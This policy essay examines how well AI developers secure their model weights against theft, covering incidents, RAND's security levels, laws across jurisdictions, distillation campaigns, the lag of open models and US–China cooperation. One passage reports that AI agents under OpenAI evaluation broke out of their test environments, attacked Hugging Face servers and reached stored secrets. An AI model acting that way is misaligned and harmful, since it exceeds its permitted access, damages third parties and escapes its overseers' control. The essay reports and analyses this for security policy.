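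Anthropic and Cathedral disagree about how much Cathedral saw. Big Bang News' *Hackeo a Anthropic* (2026) describes a draft report in which Cathedral claimed access to meeting transcripts, salaries and internal messages, some of them about advanced models. Anthropic said Cathedral had accessed a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, and denied that it had reached source code or weights. Anthropic also called Cathedral's national-security framing exaggerated.

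If Anthropic's account is right, the incident suggests that the company keeps its model weights apart from its office software, which is mildly good news. Anthropic's monitoring also caught some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company ended the access the same day. But the intruder was a start-up hoping for a bounty. A foreign intelligence service would have tried harder to stay hidden, and could have used salaries and internal messages to decide which employees to approach. In July, researchers from a firm called Hacktron AI similarly got into OpenAI's internal systems through flaws in its developer forum and earned a reward for it.

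The best-known prosecution is of an insider, Linwei Ding, a Google engineer whom American prosecutors charged with stealing confidential information about AI chips. Ferra.ru's *Google и др. раскритиковали за слабую защиту ИИ* described the case in 2024 as an alleged theft for a Chinese start-up, and a jury in San Francisco convicted him in January 2026. Ding took documents, which an employee can copy gradually over months. Frontier weights are far larger, and moving terabytes should be easier to notice if anyone is watching for it. The case therefore shows that rivals benefit from insiders at leading AI companies, but it is weaker evidence on whether an insider could steal a model undetected.

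An arrest in October 2026 may involve a cruder kind of spying. *Стартъп на бивши служители на Мъск проби защитата на Anthropic*, in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 часа, reports that US authorities accuse a Saudi citizen of bugging a San Francisco conference room used by an OpenAI executive. Big Bang News describes what seems to be the same case, in which an engineer allegedly recorded internal meetings with a hidden device.

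In January 2025, the security firm Wiz found that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, had left a database open to anyone on the internet. It held more than a million log entries, including users' conversations and secret keys. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz got in touch. The company publishes the weights of its main models, so they weren't at stake, but even SL1 should prevent a developer from leaving a database without a password. Still, this was one error by a company that had grown very quickly, and it isn't enough to determine DeepSeek's security level.

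RAND's scale was not designed for an attack like the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face reported that an AI agent system had carried out the entire attack and reached some internal datasets and several credentials, according to OODA Loop's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The agents turned out to be OpenAI's. OpenAI (2026) described the episode as a security incident during a model evaluation, and brought in outside specialists to work out what the models had done on its own and other companies' networks.

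The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. They also got into OpenAI's systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), citing OpenAI's technical report, reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

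Access to stored secrets doesn't by itself give access to model weights, but those secrets often include keys to other systems. The agents were already inside the company, as a disgruntled employee would be, so a developer that vets its staff carefully could still have this problem. The incident also harmed another company without anyone stealing a model, so a promise to prevent theft would not have covered it, even if the developer had kept it.

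### Less secure, or less open about it?

Almost all of this evidence is about American companies, probably because they attract more attention and disclose more rather than because they are worse at security. For example, Anthropic devoted part of a risk report in early 2026 to the security of its model weights, and its report on Claude Opus 4.6 has a section on notable security controls. No Chinese or European developer has a publicly reported SL rating, even an unverified one like those in the Financial Times.

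Chinese companies have made security promises. In December 2024, DeepSeek and sixteen others signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) compares these with the commitments sixteen companies made at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, where Zhipu was the only Chinese developer to sign. Both sets include promises to test models for severe threats and to be open about what the models can do, and some of the wording is identical.

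The Chinese text is in some ways fuller on security than the Seoul commitments. Singer finds that it has more comprehensive requirements for protecting data and critical infrastructure, and a specific line on safety measures for open-source projects. The Seoul commitments concentrate on red lines for severe risks and on what a company will do if it crosses one. They also include a promise to invest in protecting unreleased model weights from outside attackers and insiders, which is closer to what a foreign government would want to know. No one outside the companies checks whether they have kept either set of promises.

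The Chinese commitments may carry more weight in China than their voluntary status suggests. The think tank that announced them belongs to China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which also guides the industry alliance that led the effort. The alliance's earlier work contributed to binding Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, so these commitments might also later become regulation.

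American assessments of Chinese AI are much harsher. *Red Lines* (2026), by the American national-security think tank CNAS, examines seven developers: Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu. It calls their systems a serious and growing threat to US national security, and repeats a US government finding that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. The finding may be right even though CNAS writes for Washington and treats China as an adversary throughout, but it concerns how a model behaves in use. A company whose model readily follows malicious instructions could still guard its weights well.

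CNAS also gives a reason to be careful when comparing American and Chinese developers. It complains that the most rigorous research and the most important regulation have concentrated almost entirely on American developers, and that the US Department of Commerce has published only three assessments of Chinese models. The American newsletter Transformer, in *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*, judges Chinese companies' safety practices to be "much worse" than those of their American counterparts. That may be true of safety in general, but it doesn't show that Chinese companies' model weights are easier to steal, and nobody has published a comparison that would settle the question.

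Weak security at several Chinese developers may not be an urgent problem yet, because it matters only for models whose weights a company keeps private, and the best Chinese models are open. If that changed, perhaps because Beijing or the companies came to see the models as too dangerous to release, the developers' weak security would matter a great deal to everyone else.

RAND's warning about governments that use state power against developers on their own soil could apply to both China and the United States. CNAS argues that the Chinese Communist Party erases the boundaries between the state, the military and private companies. If so, the Chinese state may not need to steal a Chinese company's model, and an SL4 rating for that company would do little to reassure the US government. A Chinese official could have a similar worry about Rosen's proposal that American companies work more closely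 with the US government on security. Each government would ask whether the other country's models are safe from criminals and third countries, and would have to treat the host government's access as a separate problem.

Even less is public about European developers. The Mistral leak shows that a model could be leaked through a customer in Europe too, but it was a single leak of an older model. On present evidence, a government that wanted to help the world's least secure frontier developer could not identify it.

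### A standard for SL3

Part of the trouble is that until recently nobody had a detailed list for rating developers' security. RAND (2024) offered its benchmarks as guidelines and urged developers to start with a few priorities, including keeping copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems, giving fewer people access, setting up programmes against insider threats and inviting outsiders to test the defences. RAND found none of the priority measures in wide use, though it thought all were feasible within a year. More than two years later, the leading companies apparently still have gaps at SL3.

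RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published on 25 August 2026, turns SL3 into a standard of 262 security controls. A control is a specific measure, such as a rule about who may have an account on a system or how long to keep records of its use. RAND adapted the controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue for federal computer systems. They address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND expects developers to be able to introduce the controls in stages over six to twelve months.

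The government catalogue is practical to use because many security specialists already know it, and a company that sells to the US government probably already has some of the controls. Instead of rating a company "at or just below SL3", assessors could list which of the 262 controls it lacks. States that disagree about much else could also use the same list in their discussions.

By RAND's timetable, a developer that started when the standard came out could reach SL3 by the summer of 2027 if it is willing to spend the money and accept the inconvenience. RAND knows the subject well but doesn't run an AI company, and developers may find that some controls take longer, particularly those that change how hundreds of researchers work every day.

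Like the 2024 benchmarks, the 262 controls don't guarantee security. A control can exist on paper and fail in practice, and AI agents are now looking for flaws on a scale that few security teams have faced. The standard is also designed to stop organised crime and insiders, and a state can do much more than they can. RAND estimated in 2024 that an amateur had less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software a model runs on, while the most capable state had more than an 80% chance.

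### What the law requires

RAND's standard is not binding. Several governments now have rules on the security of frontier models, but most of these rules let developers decide how much security is enough.

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act directly requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold that today's frontier models easily exceed. The duty applies to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. This matters for international assurance because it gives the EU an unusual legal right to question American and Chinese developers about their security.

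The Act doesn't define "adequate". A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 gives companies a way to show that they comply. Under its security chapter, each signatory sets its own goal by naming the attackers its defences should stop, which must include insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. That is close to RAND's description of SL3, but the final Code doesn't require a specific RAND level. A company can therefore aim for SL3 without having to prove that it has reached it.

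The Code follows the reasoning about easier sources and requires none of this protection for a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. This exemption is sensible when the comparison is right. But a model can be worse than an open one on most tests and still be better at something dangerous, so it matters a great deal who makes the comparison.

The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents without undue delay, but it defines these mainly by the harm they cause, such as deaths or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The theft of a model may therefore not qualify until someone uses the model to cause harm. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice also agree to send the EU's AI Office an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of model weights, within five days.

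The European Commission, which includes the AI Office, gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026 and sent its first requests for information that month. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $60 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.8 billion, enough to fund substantial security work. It is too early to tell how strictly the Commission will interpret "adequate".

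California's law relies mainly on disclosure. Since January 2026, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights. A developer that breaks its own framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but this does little to constrain a developer whose framework promises little.

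The law requires developers to report stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury. A developer that discovers a theft before anyone is hurt, when a warning would be most useful, may have no duty under this law to tell the state.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with the 15 days California normally allows. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act takes effect the same day. Nee explains in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* that the Illinois act will require developers to adopt safeguards against weight theft, tampering and unauthorised access. Developers will have to protect the weights, not only describe how they do so, which is closer to the European approach than to California's.

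Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced a federal bill, the Frontier Act, in July 2026. It would let the government suspend the development or deployment of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Transformer. Suspension could prevent a developer with weak security from training a dangerous model, but it would not affect weights that had already been stolen. The same week, the head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal centre that tests AI models, resigned after three months in the job.

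In September 2026, six AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord with President Donald Trump (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. An auditor might well look at how a company protects its model weights, but the accord is voluntary, so a company that fell short would not be breaking the law.

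China's AI Safety Governance Framework, official guidance that a national standards committee first issued in 2024, lists the theft of a model's parameters among the risks that developers should address. Separately, the Cyberspace Administration of China has required network operators since November 2025 to report significant cybersecurity incidents, most of them within four hours. That deadline is far shorter than any of the American or European ones, but the rules cover damage to networks and data in general. Whether the theft of a model would count as significant may depend on how the authorities value what the thief took.

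| Jurisdiction | Duty to secure weights | Who checks | Duty to report a theft | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes: "adequate" cybersecurity for models with systemic risk | The Commission's AI Office | Within five days for signatories of the Code; for others, clear only if serious harm follows | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California | To publish and follow a framework that covers unreleased weights | No routine inspection; the attorney general can sue | Only if death or injury results; normally within 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation |
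| New York (from January 2027) | To publish and follow a safety framework | A new state office | Within 72 hours for a safety incident; unknown whether a theft without further harm counts | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois (from January 2027) | Yes: safeguards against theft, tampering and unauthorised access | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| United States, White House Accord | Voluntary internal controls; unknown whether they cover weights | An outside auditor | Unknown | None in law |
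| China | Guidance and company commitments; unknown whether any binding rule covers weights specifically | Unknown for weights; the Cyberspace Administration receives incident reports | Significant cybersecurity incidents, mostly within four hours; unknown whether a theft of weights counts | Unknown |

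## Is guarding the weights worthwhile if capabilities spread by other routes?

Bringing a developer up to SL3 costs money and slows its research, and going further costs more. A government could reasonably ask what it would gain from diplomatic efforts to secure other countries' developers as well, since rivals can copy some of a model's abilities by distillation, open models catch up with closed ones within months, and a determined state may get through any defence. The benefit depends largely on how long a guarded model stays ahead of the models anyone can download.

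### What distillation can copy

In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher" model. Companies often distil their own models, as Google does to make its cheaper Gemini Flash models. The dispute is about developers who distil a competitor's model without permission.

Helen Toner, who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, said in April that no one can steal a whole model through distillation (Toner 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). She described distillation mainly as a source of training data, which lets a developer speed up or skip some stages of building its own model. The developer still needs chips, engineers and a reasonably good model to start from, whereas a thief with the weights has the finished model.

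CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes four ways a developer can use a teacher model to train a student model: the teacher can write new training examples, reveal step-by-step reasoning that its maker would rather hide, remove errors from existing data, or grade the student's work. Grading matters most for hard tasks. A simple program can check arithmetic, but it takes a very capable model to judge whether a student has rewritten a large program in another language without losing any features.

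Distillation trains one model on another model's answers, so it should be a poor way to copy abilities that safeguards keep out of those answers, such as help with biological weapons. A thief who has the weights can retrain the model to give that help. Cyberattack skills are probably easier to copy through distillation, because they build on ordinary programming, which is common in the model's answers.

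Even officials who call distillation theft accept that it has limits. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, said in an April White House memo that the copies do not match the full capabilities of the American originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Similarly, a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents found that distillation helps developers preserve selected skills in smaller, cheaper models, as reported in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

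### The campaigns against American models

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the developers allegedly got access through resellers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

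The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much they helped. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that they came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens. A third of this would be 8 to 21 times the estimated 6.4 billion tokens in the dataset DeepSeek used to fine-tune its R1 model, though CNAS argues that it would be orders of magnitude more. The companies also took unequal shares. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. If its exchanges were of average length, it collected between 1.4 and 3.6 billion tokens, less than that one dataset. MiniMax may have collected more than 100 billion. These figures cover only the traffic that Anthropic caught, and DeepSeek may have taken more from other companies.

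On 8 September, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made a broader accusation in a joint advisory, naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (another name for Zhipu). According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies said these companies had made millions of requests to American models since at least late 2024, and that distillation was the core of their development strategy. Moonshot alone had allegedly distilled 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.

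The agencies were more careful about the Chinese state's role, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that being aware of the campaigns is different from directing them. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment.

A Chinese embassy spokesman called the accusations a "deliberate attack" on the progress of China's AI industry, according to Shepard (2026), in *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*. The next day China's commerce ministry called them baseless. In the translation in The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*, the ministry describes distillation as a neutral technique used worldwide and accuses Washington of double standards because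 American companies distil Chinese models too. This defends the practice more than it denies that the campaigns took place. The ministry had responded similarly in July to an accusation about Moonshot's Kimi K3. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* notes that the ministry flatly rejected the claim that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that the practice was widespread in both countries.

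Moonshot has denied that Kimi K3's gains came from distillation and credited changes to the model's architecture, according to Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. A Moonshot employee quoted in *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, joked that the company must have set a world record, since by his dates Fable came out only 15 days before K3. Outside researchers also complained of a lack of evidence, according to Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026).

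The 15-day argument works well against the idea that Moonshot built K3 out of Fable, but less well against the idea that it used Fable's answers to refine a nearly finished model. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Lin that efforts to stop distillation mainly affect post-training, the later stage in which a developer refines how a model performs particular tasks.

As Toner told the Senate, there is strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models, but much less about how much this helps them. The agencies consider distillation central, while Toner thinks it is probably not the main reason that Chinese developers follow so closely. Settling the question would require training the same model with and without the copied data, which CNAS estimates would take training runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars. Chinese models come closest to American ones in science and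 programming and are further behind on abstract puzzles. Distillation would produce that pattern, but one would also expect it from companies that concentrate on the skills customers pay for.

Developers can at least fight distillation while it is happening, but they cannot stop someone who already has a copy of the weights from using it. To hinder distillation, they can close accounts and hide a model's reasoning. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic also stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which was a way to extract that reasoning.

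These defences will miss some distillers and catch some innocent customers. According to Lawfare, the resale market that hides distillers also serves professors, students and hobbyists. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) warns that heavy use by an ordinary business can look much like distillation. The American agencies suggested quietly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. A wrongly suspected customer would then get worse answers without knowing why.

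Preventing distillation could make weight security more important, because a developer that relies on the outputs of a competitor's model and then loses access to them has more reason to want the model's weights.

### What an open release changes

Open release is a more serious objection to guarding weights, because it gives everyone a complete model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind closed ones overall. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months. NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* reports that this lag had been six to ten months for most of 2025, and gives Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro as examples of open models that had narrowed the gap.

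If the same lag applies to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came out in early September, an open model will match its cyber abilities between January and April 2027. This is only an extrapolation. Governments worry about the hardest tasks, such as breaking into a hardened system without human help, and open models may take longer to catch up on those than a lag measured across many tasks suggests.

Safeguards on an open model barely delay the spread of a dangerous ability. The Financial Times reported a test in which stripping open models of their safeguards took only minutes. A government that wants to know when a dangerous ability will be generally available can therefore use the date someone publishes an open model that has it.

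Open weights also help defenders. A July 2026 industry letter in favour of open weights cites the experience of Hugging Face, which used a Chinese open model to analyse the break-in by OpenAI's agents. A company can run such a model on its own machines, so it doesn't have to send the details of a breach to an outside supplier or worry that the supplier's safeguards will mistake an investigation for an attack. China's Ministry of Commerce says that nearly 200 American start-ups urged their government not to cut off Chinese open models, because this would make American companies less competitive. The ministry is not a neutral source, but the start-ups had good commercial reasons to make this appeal.

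The theft of a closed model can still do harm. When a company publishes its weights, defenders in every country get the model on the same day as attackers, whereas after a theft the thief has it and most of the potential victims don't. A publisher can also test the model first, warn software makers and hold it back if the results are bad, but a theft takes the decision to release it away from the developer and its government.

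Google and the AI Act's Code of Practice already allow weaker security for a model once open models match its capabilities, so somebody has to compare closed and open models again whenever a new one of either kind comes out.

### Can anyone keep a determined state out?

Another objection is that the most capable states will steal whatever they want, so an international effort would only hinder criminals. RAND's 2024 view that SL5 was out of reach supports this, at least for models connected to the internet.

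Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, gives the best-known reply in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, written soon after OpenAI released GPT-4.5. "Security doomer" is his half-joking name for someone who thinks that AI companies can't stop sophisticated states, or that trying would slow research too much to be worth it. He takes the position seriously. Iran went to great lengths to protect its uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, but the United States and Israel still sabotaged it with Stuxnet, an operation that reportedly cost about a billion dollars. He also accepts that no company can realistically adopt a measure that halves the speed of its research if its competitors don't slow down too.

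Brundage would have companies protect less, because he doubts they can keep most of their research ideas secret. An employee can remember an idea and pass it on in a sentence or two. Toner gives the example of an attacker who got into OpenAI's internal communication channels in 2023 and took information about how the company develops its technology. Weights are easier to protect because they fill several terabytes and hardly anyone needs to handle them directly. Customers and most researchers only need to send the model requests and read its replies.

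A developer can slow the theft of a model's weights by limiting how much data leaves the data centre. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model takes up 3 terabytes, the outgoing link is limited to 10 megabytes a second, and a thief can hide in 1% of the traffic. The thief gets 0.1 megabytes a second and needs 347 days to copy the model. If nobody limits or watches the link, and the thief can use all of a connection a hundred times faster, the same theft takes 50 minutes.

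Without such limits, the size of a model's weights does not protect them from theft. According to Toner, hackers took four terabytes from the recruitment company Mercor, about as much as a leading model's weights might occupy.

Brundage would combine limits on data with guards, close inspection of every cable, and a rule requiring several people to approve any transfer of weights. He compares the result to a deep vault, and notes that companies routinely protect cryptographic keys that would be worth billions to a thief. Weights are somewhat harder to protect, though, because a key can stay in one sealed device, whereas a popular model has to run on thousands of chips at once. He also wanted to use confidential computing, chip features that keep data encrypted while a program uses it, but acknowledged that it did not yet work for models of production size.

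He aims to make stealing a model much more expensive than building an equal one, which is more modest than making theft impossible. This makes sense against a rival superpower that could train its own. As training costs rise, though, the same state will be willing to pay more for a theft, so defences have to improve to keep up. Epoch AI projects that a training run will cost over a billion dollars by 2027, about as much as Stuxnet reportedly did. The comparison doesn't apply to a poorer state or a terrorist group, which can't build a frontier model at any price. Their alternative to theft is to wait for an open release.

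RAND and Brundage disagree less than they seem to, because RAND assessed what developers could achieve in 2024 against the strongest attackers, while Brundage described what they could build with several years of shared research. He may well be too optimistic about how soon the tools will be ready. Still, an agreement that brought every frontier developer up to SL4 could be useful, since the only remaining threat would be the highest-priority operations of a few states. Those states are also the most likely to have strong models of their own.

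### What a few months are worth

Suppose an open model equal to a guarded one appears L months after it. A thief who steals the guarded model on its first day has it L months before everyone else. A thief who succeeds t months later has a lead of only L − t months, and a theft after L months gives no lead. If L is 5 and good security delays the theft by 3 months, the thief's lead falls from 5 months to 2.

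Security that merely slows an attacker down therefore has value, because it only has to protect a model until its capabilities are available elsewhere. If L is five months, the thief who needs 347 days to copy the weights will end up with an out-of-date model.

The British institute counts the lag from a closed model's release, but the developer has the model for some time before that, so an intruder who takes it before release gains more than L. An intruder who stays inside the company's systems can also take each new model as it appears, and so stay permanently ahead of the open models.

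Defenders can use the months before an open release to prepare. With early access to the guarded model, they can look for the flaws it would expose, as Mozilla did with Firefox, and give administrators time to install the fixes. Hospitals and electricity companies can disconnect old equipment that nobody will repair. Governments can prepare for biological threats by buying protective equipment and tightening checks on synthetic DNA orders, but new vaccines take much longer.

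How much this helps depends on how long the defenders need. The table shows how many months attackers would have the model before the defences were complete. Its figures are invented, and it assumes that the defenders start on the day the guarded model is ready and that an attacker can do nothing new once the defences are complete.

| Time defenders need | Theft on the first day | No theft, open model after 4 months | No theft, open model after 12 months |
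|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 months | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 36 months | 36 | 32 | 24 |

A four-month lag is very useful when defenders need three or six months, which may be realistic for well-run software companies. When they need three years, it removes only a ninth of the exposure. Those four months could still matter a great deal if each one carried a serious risk of an epidemic. But where defences take years to build, securing the weights helps much less than a decision by every developer not to publish.

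### Will the lag stay short?

The value of weight security grows faster than the lag does. If a thief has a 2% chance each month of stealing a given model, a lag of 4 months gives the thief an average of about 5 days of early access, counting the many cases without a theft. A lag of 8 months gives about 18 days. Doubling the lag nearly quadruples the expected gain because a theft is more likely to happen before the lag ends, and each such theft gives more early access on average.

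American restrictions may already be lengthening the lag. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 limits Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. Lin reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.5, which observers had expected in November, could slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months and expects that interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

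If each release still came equally close to the frontier, lengthening the interval between Moonshot's releases would increase the average lag by about half the added time. Moonshot's next release comes, on average, half an interval after a new ability appears in a closed model, so going from 6 months to 12 would add about 3 months. Another Chinese developer might publish an equal model in the meantime, and Lin's sources think Huawei's chips could fill part of the gap by 2027.

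The lag would grow much more if the Chinese government stopped its companies from publishing their best models. Observers disagree about whether it will. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, called the July reports from China contradictory, according to NDTV. Publicly, the government firmly supports openness, and in September its commerce ministry said that China encourages open source and shares its open models with companies around the world, including American ones. A ban would undercut that claim, and Chinese companies would lose much of the foreign following their free models have won.

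But a model that finds flaws in widely used software will also find them in the software that Chinese banks and ministries run. China's government would then have much the same reason as OpenAI or Anthropic to limit who can use it. The government might also want to keep a strong model for its own intelligence services. Chinese developers could limit access before the government does, to avoid giving away a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Their past releases are weak evidence of what they would do, because no Chinese developer is publicly known to have had a model at OpenAI's Critical level and had to decide whether to publish it.

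Restriction would also hurt defenders. A small country that relies on Chinese open models to protect its networks would have to buy access to the newest models from an American or Chinese company, or do without them.

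## Would rival states help keep each other's AI models secure?

American and Chinese companies build the vast majority of the world's top AI models, so assurances between these two countries would do more good than any others. They would also be among the hardest to arrange. Both governments want to keep dangerous models away from terrorists and criminals, but each is also among those most likely to steal the other country's models.

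### Which thefts each government wants to stop

| Thief | Victim: an American developer | Victim: a Chinese developer |
|---|---|---|
| The rival government | Washington wants to stop it; Beijing may be behind it | Beijing wants to stop it; Washington may be behind it |
| A terrorist or criminal group | Both want to stop it | Both want to stop it |

The two governments' interests conflict in the top row and coincide in the bottom one. Unfortunately, most defences work against any thief. A rule that three people must approve every copy of the weights hinders both a criminal gang and a foreign intelligence service. A government that helped its rival's developers keep out criminals would therefore make its own spies' work harder.

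How much harder it becomes for a state to steal a rival's model depends on how far it helps the rival secure it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a criminal group's theft of a Chinese model would do the United States 100 units of harm, while an American agency's theft of the same model would bring it 20 units of benefit. Helping the Chinese developer reach SL3, the level that should stop crime syndicates and insiders, cuts the criminals' yearly chance of success from 10% to 2% and the agency's from 50% to 45%. On average, the United States avoids 8 units of harm a year and gives up 1 unit of benefit. Going on to SL4 cuts the criminals' chance from 2% to 1% and the agency's from 45% to 15%, so the United States avoids 1 more unit of harm a year and gives up 6 more units of benefit.

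With these numbers, Washington would help with the first step but not the second. It would help with both if it expected the harm from a criminal theft to exceed 600, which is conceivable for a model that could help someone make a new biological weapon. The same reasoning applies to Beijing.

States' interests in the bottom row are less aligned than they look, because a government may tolerate criminals who attack only foreigners. The rows are also connected, because a government that steals a model creates a second copy, behind a second set of defences, that a criminal group can also try to steal.

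The best Chinese models are open, and the closed models with the highest published danger ratings are American. For now, Beijing therefore probably has more to gain from assurances about American developers than Washington has from assurances about Chinese ones.

### Why a government might help its rival

Chan's *AI risks from non-state actors* proposes three ways for the United States and China to act on their common interest. The essay is the first in a collection by American and Chinese members of an unofficial dialogue that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run since 2019.

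He would start with common guidelines on what models may tell users about cyberattacks, chemical weapons and biological weapons. Without them, he expects "safety arbitrage", in which malicious groups use whichever country's models have the loosest restrictions. Thieves can similarly target the developer with the weakest security.

Chan also wants the two countries to share information about people who try to misuse models, including examples of their requests and likely suspects. The countries have cooperated before, to a limited degree, against terrorism, cybercrime and drugs. Finally, he recommends emergency lines between the governments. An attacker might make an attack on one country look as if it came from the other, and a quick call could clear up the mistake before anyone retaliated.

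None of these proposals requires either country to describe how its developers guard their weights. That makes them easier to accept, but it also means they do little to prevent theft. Sharing information about suspects would help most, since a group that has tried to break into one country's developers may well try the other's.

Qi Haotian, a Chinese member of the dialogue, agrees with Chan that preventing such harm is in both countries' interest and is "not a concession to geopolitical rivals". Qi recommends small, well-defined steps, such as both countries adopting the same basic safeguards in parallel. This approach would suit weight security because each government could tell its own developers to follow the same list of controls without having to advise the other. But Qi warns against broad limits on the spread of AI capabilities, which could hold back poorer countries. Those countries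 might see a security agreement between the two leading powers as a plan to keep the technology from them.

Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings supports Chan's proposals but doubts that they are enough. He thinks they will work only if the major powers act together and don't use advanced technologies against one another. He also points out that computers and biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive physical footprint that makes other weapons easier to control. His doubt about cooperation is particularly serious for model theft, because the governments that would have to act together also spy on each other.

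### Locks for a rival's weapons

The United States has helped a rival with security before. During the Cold War, it shared the technology for permissive action links, coded locks that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation, with the Soviet Union to reduce the risk of an accidental or rogue launch, according to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025). Sharing it was in America's own interest, because an unauthorised Soviet launch would do as much damage to an American city as an authorised one.

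The United States did not manage to do the same with China or Pakistan. RAND writes that circumstances tended to favour sharing in both cases, but that the lack of earlier engagement hindered it. American policymakers also feared that the locks would increase the overall risk in Pakistan's case, because Pakistan might keep its weapons at a higher state of readiness if it had more control over their launch.

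RAND thinks the history of engagement between experts was an important reason the Soviet case succeeded. It recommends that American AI safety specialists get to know their Chinese counterparts now, even if the meetings achieve little at first. Three cases are not much evidence that such engagement matters, and the Soviet Union differed from Pakistan in other ways. For example, it already had a very large arsenal on alert, so locks could hardly have made it readier to fire. Still, meetings take few resources, and a government is unlikely to take security advice from strangers in a rival country.

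The RAND commentary doesn't specify whether the Americans handed over designs or only explained the principle. For AI models, the principles are already public. RAND has published its 262 controls for SL3, and a security team in Beijing or Hangzhou can use them without any agreement between governments.

Better weight security at a Chinese developer would keep out American intelligence agencies as well as criminals, which is an important difference from nuclear locks. Those locks hardly hindered American intelligence, because nobody in Washington was counting on stealing Soviet warheads.

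### What rivals can safely share

RAND is mainly concerned that techniques for making AI safer can also make it more capable or more useful to a rival. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers works equally well for instilling American values and those of the Chinese Communist Party. A developer could also use a test of a model's cyberattack skills to train it in those skills. Research on the inner workings of models has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs, which would especially help Chinese developers who can't buy the best chips.

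Weight security mostly avoids this problem, since restricting who may copy a model's weights doesn't make the model more capable. But it has its own version of the Pakistan problem, because a developer that trusts its defences may feel free to train a more dangerous model than it otherwise would.

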